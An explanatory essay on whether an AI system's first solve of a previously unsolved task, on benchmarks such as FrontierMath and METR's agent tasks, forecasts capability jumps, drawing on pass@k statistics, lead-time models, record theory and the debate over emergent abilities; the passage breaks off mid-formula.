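# First solutions of previously unsolved tasks as leading indicators of AI capability jumps

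## What counts as a first solve, and what it is supposed to predict

Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, on which a system earns a score. Most attention goes to that score and how fast it rises. A first solve, by contrast, is the first recorded success by any AI system on a particular task. Some forecasters treat first solves as a leading indicator, meaning a measure that regularly moves before the quantity they want to forecast. They think a single success on a hard problem, even one that the system cannot repeat on demand, is an early sign of a larger rise in capability.

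Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made the claim most clearly in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025). FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Burnham compared the best score any model had reached in a single run (29% at the time) with the share of problems that at least one model had solved at least once (57%). The single-run score is more useful to someone who wants to use a model on such problems today. Burnham argued that the share ever solved is a better guide to what later models will do, because if a model can find the right ideas for a problem at all, later models are more likely to solve that problem reliably.

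A crude model in a footnote to the piece helps explain the reasoning. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a system gets each step right half the time. It will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, so it needs roughly 700 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. Burnham would still call that problem within reach. If a later system gets each step right nine times in ten, it will solve the whole problem in about one attempt out of three, without using any idea the earlier system lacked. But if there is one step that a system never gets right, no number of attempts will help.

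Burnham limited this reasoning to tests where random guessing scores about zero. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so guesses are almost never right. On a test with four options per question, a system guessing blindly would get about 99% of the questions right at least once in sixteen runs, which would not be evidence of capability.

### The measures, on a benchmark of ten tasks

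A hypothetical benchmark with ten tasks helps distinguish the terms. A new model attempts all ten four separate times, and an older, weaker model has one recorded run.

| Task | New model, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| 2 | solved | solved | solved | solved | – |
| 3 | solved | solved | solved | solved | – |
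| 4 | solved | solved | – | – | – |
| 5 | solved | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | – | – | – | solved | – |
| 7 | – | – | – | – | solved |
| 8, 9, 10 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Average score | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The average score is the share of tasks a system solves in one run. The new model's score ranges from 30% to 50% across four runs. Its pass@1, the single-attempt success rate, is the mean of those scores, 40%. A developer who reports only the best run would publish 50%.

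Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. The new model has solved tasks 1 to 6 at least once, so its pass@4 is 60%. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) defines the measure for a single task as the probability of at least one success in k submissions, then averages over tasks. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the measure to the paper by Chen and colleagues on the Codex programming model and points out that it assumes independent attempts. Attempts are not independent if the system reads its failed first attempt before making the second.

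The ever-solved share is the share of tasks that any model has solved in any recorded run. Epoch AI calls it "pass@the-kitchen-sink". Here it is 70%, because the older model once solved task 7, which the new model has failed four times. While the set of tasks stays fixed, this share cannot fall. It also depends on how many runs are recorded, so extra attempts can raise it even if the models haven't improved.

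Suppose a third model solves tasks 1, 2, 3 and 8. Its average score is 40%, no better than before, but task 8 is a first solve, so the ever-solved share rises to 80%. The disagreement over first solves is about cases like this, where a model solves a previously unsolved task but the average score doesn't improve.

All of these measures give a task either full marks or none, as does FrontierMath, which awards one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A partial-credit measure rises with progress within a task. If task 9 takes ten steps, and successive models complete three, six and then eight of them, partial credit rises while the average score and the ever-solved share don't change. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students, scores each solution from 0 to 7, although its graders give part marks sparingly. Partial credit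 is an alternative to the first solve as an early sign, since it can rise before any model solves the task.

A capability jump is a rise in performance well above what the earlier trend on the same measure implied. If the best pass@1 on the invented benchmark went 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% over four quarters, then 45% in the next quarter would continue the trend, while 70% would be a jump. If a model reached 70% by solving tasks 1 to 7, all of which some model had solved before, Burnham would count that purely as better reliability. If it got there by solving tasks 8 and 9 while still failing two of the older ones, Burnham would see a meaningful advance in capability.

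### Tasks that people have solved, and tasks that nobody has

Most benchmark tasks have known answers, so a first solve on one of them is a first only for AI. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest part of FrontierMath, describes a problem that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved in two separate runs and that no other model had solved. Researchers can give the same problem to later models many times to measure the lead time, which is the time from the first solve to reliable success. Reliable success here means success in at least half of attempts, unless another level is stated.

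A task may look unsolved because its answer key is wrong, and correcting the key can then produce a first solve without any change in the models. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems.

Epoch AI launched a separate benchmark for open problems in January 2026. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes these as unsolved research questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer, each paired with a computer program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that the first one solved by AI was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to prove it then and in several later attempts. Brian had rated it "moderately interesting", the lowest of the benchmark's four grades of significance.

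A success of this sort is more impressive but harder to use as a data point. Once someone publishes the solution, the next system can look it up, so Epoch AI planned from the outset to withdraw problems after they were solved. This makes it impossible to measure a clean success rate for later models, and therefore a lead time on the same task.

An unsolved problem is not necessarily hard. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that many of them never attracted much attention and were eventually solved with modest effort by people or by AI. Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose open problems that were both significant and difficult. He chose 68, about a tenth of the Erdős problems still open in August 2026.

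It can also be unclear whether to credit a solution to humans or to AI. In August 2026 Epoch AI credited humans with solving one of its open problems, about the Mathieu group M23 (a finite group of symmetries), because the people who solved it with AI help could not clearly separate their reasoning from the AI's. The next month it added a third label, "human + AI", and suggested that analysts who need a yes-or-no count treat such cases as AI solutions; the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* records both decisions. Changes to the crediting rules can therefore raise a count of first solves by AI.

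By July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls these results an "existence proof". They establish that AI can do such work, but not how often it succeeds. Calculating a success rate requires the total number of tasks and attempts, including the failures. A curated list of problems supplies the number of tasks but does not by itself supply the number of attempts, because a company can try every problem on the list in private and announce only the one it solved.

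### Three possible targets of the forecast

"This means something big is coming" can stand for at least three different forecasts, and they need different evidence.

The most modest forecast is that later systems will solve the same task reliably. Burnham's argument directly supports this forecast, and on human-solved tasks anyone can check it by running the task again. It is also of the least practical interest, since few people care about task 8 for its own sake.

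A bolder forecast is that systems will soon solve similar tasks. Whether a first solve supports that forecast depends heavily on how the system solved the task. At the 2024 IMO, Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes machine-checkable proofs, solved the sixth problem, which almost no human contestant had solved. In Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), Burnham was unimpressed by the proof. Human solvers build up abstract facts about the function in the problem, whereas AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly, producing a long, tedious analysis of cases. Burnham thought most mathematicians would regard that method as a dead end for interesting problems. If so, the success is weak evidence that AI will solve the next hard problem.

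Burnham wrote that piece just before the 2025 contest and gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of a gold medal, but nearly all of that probability came from scenarios that would reveal little about new abilities. Experimental language models from Google and OpenAI, rather than AlphaProof, earned the first gold-medal scores by AI, each solving the same five of the six problems. Burnham's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) compares the problems on a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five solved problems rated between 5 and 25. AlphaProof had already solved a 40, and a Google language model had solved a 30 in May. No system solved the sixth problem, which rated 50. The improvement was in reliability, since each model had only one submission and left no logical gaps.

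The case shows that the definition is loose. Every newly written problem is one that no AI system has solved, so any success on it technically counts as a first solve. That success is informative only if the problem is harder than those AI had solved before, or different in kind. A medal is a poor guide to whether it is, because the threshold for gold depends on how well the human contestants did.

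The boldest forecast from a first solve is a broad jump, a rise in capability across many domains at once. This may be possible, because scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across subjects that seem unrelated. Epoch AI combines these scores into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the correlation without choosing between them. One is that developers work separately on each domain and make sure that every release improves in many of them, in which case a first solve in mathematics would be little evidence of progress in law. The other is that there is some underlying general ability, in which case a breakthrough in one domain is evidence about the rest. But if the second explanation is right, the index should also detect a general improvement from ordinary scores, so there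 would be no need to watch for first solves.

### What makes a leading indicator good

Economists have looked for early signs of recession since the 1930s, and their experience provides four tests for all evidence on first solves, whether from mathematics, hacking exercises or chess. A good indicator has a steady lead time, gives few false alarms, misses few jumps, and adds information that the existing trend lacks. *Leading Indicators* (Marcellino, 2005) surveys the field and lists the criteria that Moore and Shiskin formalised in 1967, which start with consistent timing and include prompt, accurate data.

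An indicator with a steady lead time is hard to build. *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* reports that the US government revised its index of leading indicators in 1993, and that even the new version, when applied to past data, turned down anywhere from five to twenty months before a peak in the economy. Under a common rule of thumb that ignores declines shorter than three months, the older version missed the recessions that began in 1981 and 1990. It also fell sharply in 1984, but no recession followed.

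A longer false alarm began in July 2022, when the Conference Board, the business research group that now publishes the index, said the index signalled a recession. In *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, Ozyildirim (2022) expected the downturn to start around the end of that year or early in 2023. The group repeated the warning every month until February 2024, while output, hiring and consumer spending all stayed above trend, according to Burns (2024) in *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession*. The *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* of the NBER, which dates American recessions, still lists April 2020 as the most recent trough.

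False alarms and misses trade off against each other. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, set a threshold for each indicator to balance the two risks, and they treat a signal as a warning about the next 24 months only. Forecasters who use first solves also need a threshold and a time window. If they require three successes in ten attempts instead of counting any single success, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more jumps. Unless they name a period in advance, no first solve can be counted as a false alarm, because the jump might always come later.

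*Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* also recommends a diversified group of economic indicators over any one series, because each indicator works in some conditions and fails in others. The ever-solved share is a composite of this kind because it adds up many first solves, so it may be a better indicator than a single success that makes the news. But a composite can also lose its predictive value. Marcellino calls changes in the leading properties of variables over time the biggest problem in the field. Financial indicators that had worked very well in the 1980s, for example, were of little use in the next two recessions. For the same reason, a lead time from chess may not carry over to mathematics.

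Added information is the test that first solves are most likely to fail. A system must solve a task once before it can solve it half the time, so a first solve always comes before reliable success, and that order alone doesn't show that first solves have predictive value. On a benchmark where scores rise every quarter, the average will be higher after almost any date, including the date of a first solve. Economists deal with this by asking whether an indicator improves a forecast that already uses the target's past values, and Marcellino lists several statistical methods for doing so. For the ten-task benchmark, the equivalent is to make two forecasts of next year's pass@1, one from its past values alone and one that also uses the ever-solved share, and see which is more accurate.

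## Theory: what one success says about the success rate

A first solve helps a forecaster only if it reveals how often the system would succeed again, or how soon later systems will succeed regularly. Elementary probability partly answers both questions and shows how first solves can appear when no system has improved.

### Estimating the success rate

Let p be the probability that a system solves a task in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the system fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

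1 − (1 − p)^k

A system with a success rate of 1% has a 10% chance of solving the task within ten attempts, a 63% chance within a hundred and a 95% chance within three hundred.

Estimating p from an observed success is much less precise than calculating the chance of a success from p. The chance of exactly one success in N attempts is Np(1 − p)^(N−1), which is highest at p = 1/N, so after one success in a hundred attempts the natural estimate is 1%. But a system with a rate of 0.1% would produce the same result 9% of the time, and a system with a rate of 3% would do so 15% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.025% to 5.4%, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. If the researchers stopped at their first success, on the hundredth attempt, the upper limit falls to 3.7%.

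A hundred failures in a row would leave a similar upper limit. By the statistical "rule of three", after N failures and no successes, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)^N equal to 5% and solving for p, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At that confidence level, a hundred failures rule out success rates above about 3%, but the task may still be impossible for the system. The first success removes that possibility. In Burnham's ten-step model, it shows that the system can get each step right at least some of the time.

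The rule of three overstates the upper bound on the success rate when N is small, but the exact bound can still be high. METR, a research non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, runs a model six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If all six runs fail, the success rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. On a benchmark with only a few runs per task, current systems may therefore be able to solve some "unsolved" tasks fairly often, and a first solve on one of them may require only one more run.

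Across a whole benchmark, pass@k depends on how p varies from task to task. METR reports that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours for a human expert, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each of those tasks had a success rate of one half, six runs per task would have solved 98% of them at least once. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For 83% of system-task pairs, all runs had the same outcome. If task length determined p, that figure would be only about 60%. More attempts therefore help less on METR's tasks than the average success rate would suggest. The section on repeated sampling uses measured pass@k curves to test how far this holds elsewhere.

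### From the first solve to reliable success

To predict when the success rate p will reach a given level, a forecaster has to assume something about how p grows. It can't grow in a straight line for long, because it can't exceed 100%. Forecasters often use the log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which have no upper limit. The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above it.

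Suppose the log-odds of success on a task grow by g a year, and developers make N attempts with each new system. A first solve becomes likely when p reaches about 1/N. The odds are then 1 to N − 1, so the log-odds are −ln(N − 1). They have to rise to zero before the system solves the task half the time, which takes

ln(N − 1)/g years

If g is 2 a year, a hundred attempts give a lead time of (ln 99)/2, or 2.3 years. With a thousand attempts, the first solve comes earlier, so the lead time is longer, about 3.5 years.

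METR's data allow an estimate of g. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It finds the horizon by fitting a logistic curve, on which the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time the task length doubles. Two points on the curve are enough to calculate its steepness. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its odds of success were therefore 1 to 1 at 59 minutes and 4 to 1 at 15 minutes. Cutting the task length to about a quarter multiplied the odds by four, so each halving roughly doubled them.

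So when a model's time horizon doubles, its odds of success on a task of fixed length also double. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of the time horizon at about 3.6 months. If the curve has kept its 2025 slope, the odds also double every 3.6 months, which makes g about 2.3 a year. After a first solve in a hundred attempts, the odds need 6.6 doublings, or 24 months, to rise from 1:99 to even.

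| Attempts per first solve (N) | Success rate at first solve | Lead time, logistic curve | Lead time, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 1% | 24 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 36 months | 12 months |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 48 months | 13 months |

The last column replaces the logistic curve with the one that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* examines, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. Burnham's ten-step task works this way. A system that gets each step right half the time has a half-life of one step, and it needs a half-life of ten steps to solve the task half the time. That tenfold increase in time horizon, or 3.3 doublings, takes 12 months. Under the logistic curve, the same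 improvement in success rate takes three years.

The two curves are close between 50% and 80%, where most of the evidence lies, but far apart at 1%, where first solves happen. METR's fit can't be used to tell which is right, because its curve has only two parameters and does not fit the top and bottom of the range separately (METR, 2026). Better performance on tasks near a model's 20% horizon can lower its estimated 80% horizon. Any lead time measured from a 1% success rate is therefore an extrapolation.

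METR's curve is also an average over many tasks, which makes it flatter than the curves for individual tasks. If models go from never solving a task to always solving it within a few months, but at a different date for each task, the share of tasks solved rises slowly. GPT-5's results allow a rough correction. If the log-odds of success on tasks near its horizon follow a bell curve, and each task had six runs, then the log-odds on an individual task rise about three times as fast as the average curve implies. The lead time after one success in a hundred attempts would then be about eight months instead of 24.

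That correction assumes that tasks hard for one model are also hard for the next. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows for an additional effect specific to each pairing of AI system and task. If that effect is large, a new model's result on a task is nearly independent of its predecessor's, and it may fail a task its predecessor solved, as the new model did with task 7 in the ten-task example.

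The assumption that log-odds grow steadily is better supported. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI system's ability directly on the log-odds scale, without assuming that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. After rescaling, their estimates nearly matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons (R² = 0.996), and those logarithms had grown at a roughly steady rate. The result also depends little on how accurately METR timed its human experts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. But the pace has changed between periods. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* cites METR's earlier doubling time of 212 days, which would put the lead time for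 N = 100 at nearly four years.

Even with the curve and the pace fixed, one success is a poor basis for estimating the lead time. The confidence interval for one success in a hundred attempts, from 0.025% to 5.4%, corresponds to lead times of 43 to 15 months. On the logistic curve, every tenfold increase in the number of attempts also adds a year to the lead time. If a company tried a mathematics problem 10,000 times in private and outsiders believe it tried a hundred times, they will expect reliable success two years too soon. The lead times observed in cyber security tests, where researchers publish their attempts, are a better guide than any of these calculations.

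### First solves when nothing has improved

If a system has a 0.1% success rate on each of a hundred unsolved tasks, one run through all of them will most likely solve nothing. A thousand runs will solve about 63 of the tasks at least once. The share of tasks ever solved rises from zero to about 63%, though the system is no more capable than before. First solves will therefore become more frequent if AI systems become cheaper to run or developers become willing to spend more on hard problems, even without any gain in capability.

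Selection makes a system's successes look more impressive than they are, because people hear about the tasks it solved, and it was lucky on some of them. When someone repeats the test, that luck is gone and the results fall back towards the system's true rate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

How far the success rate falls on a second run depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that, of 1,000 unsolved tasks, 900 have a success rate of 0.1% and 100 have a rate of 10%. In one run, the system solves about eleven. On a second run it will solve only one of those eleven, on average, so the first results greatly overstate what it can repeat. But this repeat success rate of 9% is still more than eight times the average rate across all 1,000 tasks, because about ten of the eleven solved tasks come from the easier group, which makes up only a tenth of the set. Even after allowing for luck,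 first solves therefore help identify which tasks are nearly within reach, which the average score can't do because it treats all tasks alike.

A first solve on a task harder than any that AI had solved before is a kind of record, and statisticians have worked out how records behave when nothing improves. Suppose someone draws n numbers at random from an unchanging source. Each of the n draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the last one is a record with probability 1/n. Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of records:

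1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

For large n the sum is about ln n + 0.58, as *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives. A hundred draws produce about five records, a thousand about seven or eight, and a million about fourteen.

In this setting, a new record does not help predict later ones. *Records in a changing world* notes that whether one draw is a record is independent of whether any other draw was. After a record on draw 100, there is an even chance that the next one comes by draw 200, but the expected wait is infinite because a few possible waits are extremely long. Given the date of a late record, however, the previous record came on average about half as far into the sequence.

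### Records in speedrunning and machine learning

The gaps between records can be used to test the idea that nothing is improving. If a source never changes, each record takes on average about 2.7 times as many draws as the one before. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) looked for this pattern in two large collections of records. The first came from speedrunning, where players compete to finish a computer game fastest. It held 1,731 records from 25 categories, which were all the categories with at least 50 world records among the 100 most popular games on the sport's main website. The second held 1,552 improvements on the best previous result across 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021.

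The gaps between records in both collections were constant or grew slowly, so Erdil and Sevilla rejected the hypothesis of a constant rate of attempts from an unchanging source. That doesn't prove that the players or the AI systems improved. The economist Charles Jones has proposed a model in which the number of attempts grows exponentially, which produces records at regular intervals even if the source never changes. Erdil and Sevilla disliked this explanation because it can fit any history of records if you can freely choose both the source and the number of attempts. This objection is weaker for AI, since companies know how many attempts they make. If they published those numbers, outsiders could check whether the number of attempts alone explains a run of first solves.

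Erdil and Sevilla mainly studied the size of improvements. They found that a power law describes the trend well, with each new record tending to bring a smaller gain than the last. By their estimates, the tenth improvement is typically about 12% as large as the first in a speedrun and about 27% as large on a machine-learning benchmark, where they measured improvements in log-odds. They tested the power law on 254 benchmarks by using the earlier improvements on each to predict the latest one. Its average error was 10.6%, against 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. A model in which gains shrink exponentially did almost as well, and the benchmark series were too short to tell the two apart.

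Improvements varied widely around this trend. The top of the 95% range for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla calculated that roughly one in 50 improvements should be about ten times larger than the recent norm. Their model's errors were consistent with this, as about 2% of the improvements were off by a factor of more than seven. They illustrated the one-in-50 figure with a benchmark that has 55 improvements, but the longest series in their data had 13, so a jump of this size would probably never have happened on a typical benchmark of that era.

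It is harder to tell from Erdil and Sevilla's study whether one record makes a larger one more likely. Their model rules this out by assuming that each deviation from the trend is independent of the last. For the speedruns, they also tested a moving average of recent gains, which predicts large improvements after large improvements. When they squared the errors, which gives the biggest misses the most weight, the moving average had an error of 3.32%, practically the same as always predicting no change (3.33%). The power law's error was 3.20%. The moving average did beat the no-change forecast on absolute error, so recent gains had some value for predicting routine progress. But every method did poorly on the few very large improvements, which are the ones that matter for a leading indicator.

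In a few of the 25 speedrun categories, progress also switched abruptly from slow to fast, which is closer to what people mean by a capability jump. No category appeared to show more than one such switch. There were too few switches to model, let alone to find out what came just before them.

### When the average score is enough

The Rasch model, a version of which Nguyen and Fithian use, assigns one number to a system's ability and another to each task's difficulty, and sets the log-odds of success equal to ability minus difficulty. Under this model, when a system attempts a fixed set of tasks, its average score contains all the information the results provide about its ability. This is awkward for anyone who watches first solves, because knowing which tasks the system solved adds nothing to the estimate of its ability once the score is known. The reason is that ability enters the probability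 of the results through a factor that is the same for every success, whichever task it was.

In the ten-task example, this means that a model which solves tasks 1, 2, 3 and 8 gets the same ability estimate as one which solves tasks 1, 2, 3 and 4, even though task 8 had never been solved before. Its success on the harder task 8 is exactly offset by its failure on the easier task 4.

The conclusion no longer holds if task 8 requires a skill that the other tasks don't. Success on task 8 is then evidence about that skill, which the average hides. Nguyen and Fithian assume that one number per AI system and one per task are enough, so their good fit with METR's trend doesn't settle whether some tasks require a separate skill. That question is the theoretical version of the disagreement over what Burnham calls a meaningful advance.

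Even if ability is a single quantity, the average measures it well only when some tasks are neither hopeless nor trivial for the system. The average works best on a benchmark with evenly spread difficulties. For example, if each of 40 tasks is one unit of log-odds harder than the last, a system whose ability lies in the middle would solve about 20 in a single run and about 25 at least once in a hundred runs. Two units of progress, which take about ten months at g = 2.3, would raise those numbers to 22 and 27. The number solved at least once stays five tasks above the average, so a forecaster can calculate either from the other, and first solves add no information.

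The worst case is a benchmark on which every task is out of reach. Suppose a system has a success rate of 0.0045%, or log-odds of −10, on each of 50 tasks. If a later system gains four units of log-odds, 40% of the way to even odds, its success rate rises to 0.25%. A single run through the benchmark will still score zero 88% of the time. With a hundred runs on every task, however, the earlier system would most likely solve none of the tasks, while the later one would solve about 11 at least once.

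The average over the same 5,000 attempts would also have risen, from almost no successes to about 12, so this example doesn't favor first solves as clearly as it seems to. Both measures detect the progress because of the extra attempts. A published score loses this information if it rests on one run or rounds 0.25% down to zero.

First solves are most useful when task difficulties come in clumps. If half the tasks on a benchmark are easy and the other half are equally hard, the average score stays near 50% while ability rises between the two levels, then climbs quickly as the hard tasks come within reach. With a hundred attempts per task, the first solves in the hard group come when ability is still 4.6 log-odds units below the level needed to solve those tasks half the time, and the average still looks flat. Nguyen and Fithian found such a clump among METR's tasks, where those that take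 people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems. As a result, raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A first solve inside this clump can correctly predict a rapid rise on the neighbouring tasks, but that rise comes largely from METR's choice of tasks and might not appear on a benchmark with a different mix.

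On a small benchmark that is almost entirely unsolved, the average score and the number of first solves are nearly the same measure. If no system has ever solved any of 50 tasks and a new model solves two in one run, its average score of 4% consists entirely of first solves. Extrapolating from such a score means forecasting from one or two successes, with all the uncertainty that involves. The same can happen in a larger benchmark if only a few of its tasks are near the limit of what systems can do. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, pointed out that METR then had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two more solves would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

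## Experiments on emergent abilities and the choice of metric

When most of a benchmark's tasks are too hard for AI systems, the average score can stay near zero even as the systems improve. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether any other measurement changes during this period. If one does, forecasters could use it to anticipate a capability jump before any system solves one of these tasks. Otherwise, the first solution may be their earliest warning.

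Most of the experiments compare language models of different scale. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is lower when it gives the correct token a higher probability. Loss falls so smoothly with scale that developers can fit a curve, called a scaling law, to small models and use it to predict the loss of much larger ones, but scores on particular tasks change less smoothly.

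### A flat line, then a sharp rise

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted such an ability. In the paper's main set of examples, each prompt contained a few solved questions followed by a new one. Scores stayed near chance over a wide range of scale, then rose well above it.

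On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better.

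A model's failure at a task did not reliably predict that larger models would fail too. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, couldn't beat chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had proposed. Factors other than size also affected whether a model beat chance. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance although larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not.

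These are jumps in average scores over many questions of one type, which is what first solves are supposed to predict. Wei and colleagues also looked for an earlier signal by measuring the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The loss improved among small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also thought that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, since many occurred on classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps.

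### How steady improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp rises came from researchers' choice of metric. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and errors are independent, it gets an entire L-token answer right with probability q^L.

| Chance of getting each token right (q) | Whole 5-token answer right | Whole 20-token answer right | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
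|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0% | 0.000001% | 12 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.004% | 8 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

As per-token accuracy q rises from 40% to 80%, the number of wrong tokens falls by two thirds, but a model would still get only about one answer fully right on a test of a hundred 20-token answers. As q rises from 80% to 99%, the score rises from 1% to 82%. The model has an even chance of getting at least one answer fully right when q is about 78%, and it gets half of them right when q is about 97%. The first success therefore comes before reliable success, but long after the number of wrong tokens starts to fall. Burnham's ten-step task works the same way, with steps in place of tokens.

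Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exactly correct answers, accuracy on problems with longer answers showed the familiar sharp rise with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct them, the improvement became smooth. They also kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, and every model then scored above chance. Some models had seemed to lack the ability because earlier tests were too small to detect their low success rates.

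They could not query most of the other models with reported emergent abilities, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability. Both are common ways to score BIG-Bench tasks, so some concentration is to be expected. They ran a more direct test on the LaMDA models, whose outputs were available. The jumps these models showed under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer.

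In their last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergence. They tested a family of networks that compress and reconstruct pictures, and the error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted only the pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability to reconstruct pictures suddenly. They got a similar result with image classifiers by giving credit only when a classifier labelled every picture in a set correctly.

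These experiments show that the choice of metric can make a capability appear to jump. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that this explains every jump, and they said that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Some tasks are all or nothing

Partial solutions to many tasks have no value. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a proof with one false step may prove nothing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) replies to the mirage argument on these grounds, noting that the metric people care about in practice and in policy may be discontinuous. If a model goes from solving 1% of such tasks to solving 82%, its users experience a jump, even if its token-level score improved smoothly.

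A smooth substitute is therefore useful to a forecaster only if it predicts the score on the real task. In the q^L model it does, because q^L can be calculated from q. But a small error in forecasting q becomes a large error in the forecast score. If a forecaster expects q to reach 96% and it reaches 94%, the forecast score on 20-token answers is 44% and the actual score is 29%. A real model's errors on different tokens are also not independent, so the formula is only approximate even when q is known exactly.

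A continuous measure does not always remove the jump. Snell and colleagues scored models on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, by the probability given to the correct answer, and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise. This counts against the idea that all emergence comes from strict scoring. It also means that continuous measures sometimes give no early warning.

### Forecasting from near-zero scores

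Several groups then tried to predict the strict score itself. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured tiny success rates directly. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two pass, up to a limit such as 100,000. If r answers pass in K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. One success in 20,000 samples gives 0.005%, which a test with one answer per question would almost certainly record as zero.

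This estimate is too high on average. If the true rate is 1% and sampling stops at the first success, the average estimate is 4.7%, because some runs succeed within the first few samples. The overestimate is proportionally larger for rarer successes, so it can make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

Hu and colleagues expected the success rate to follow

exp(−cN^(−α))

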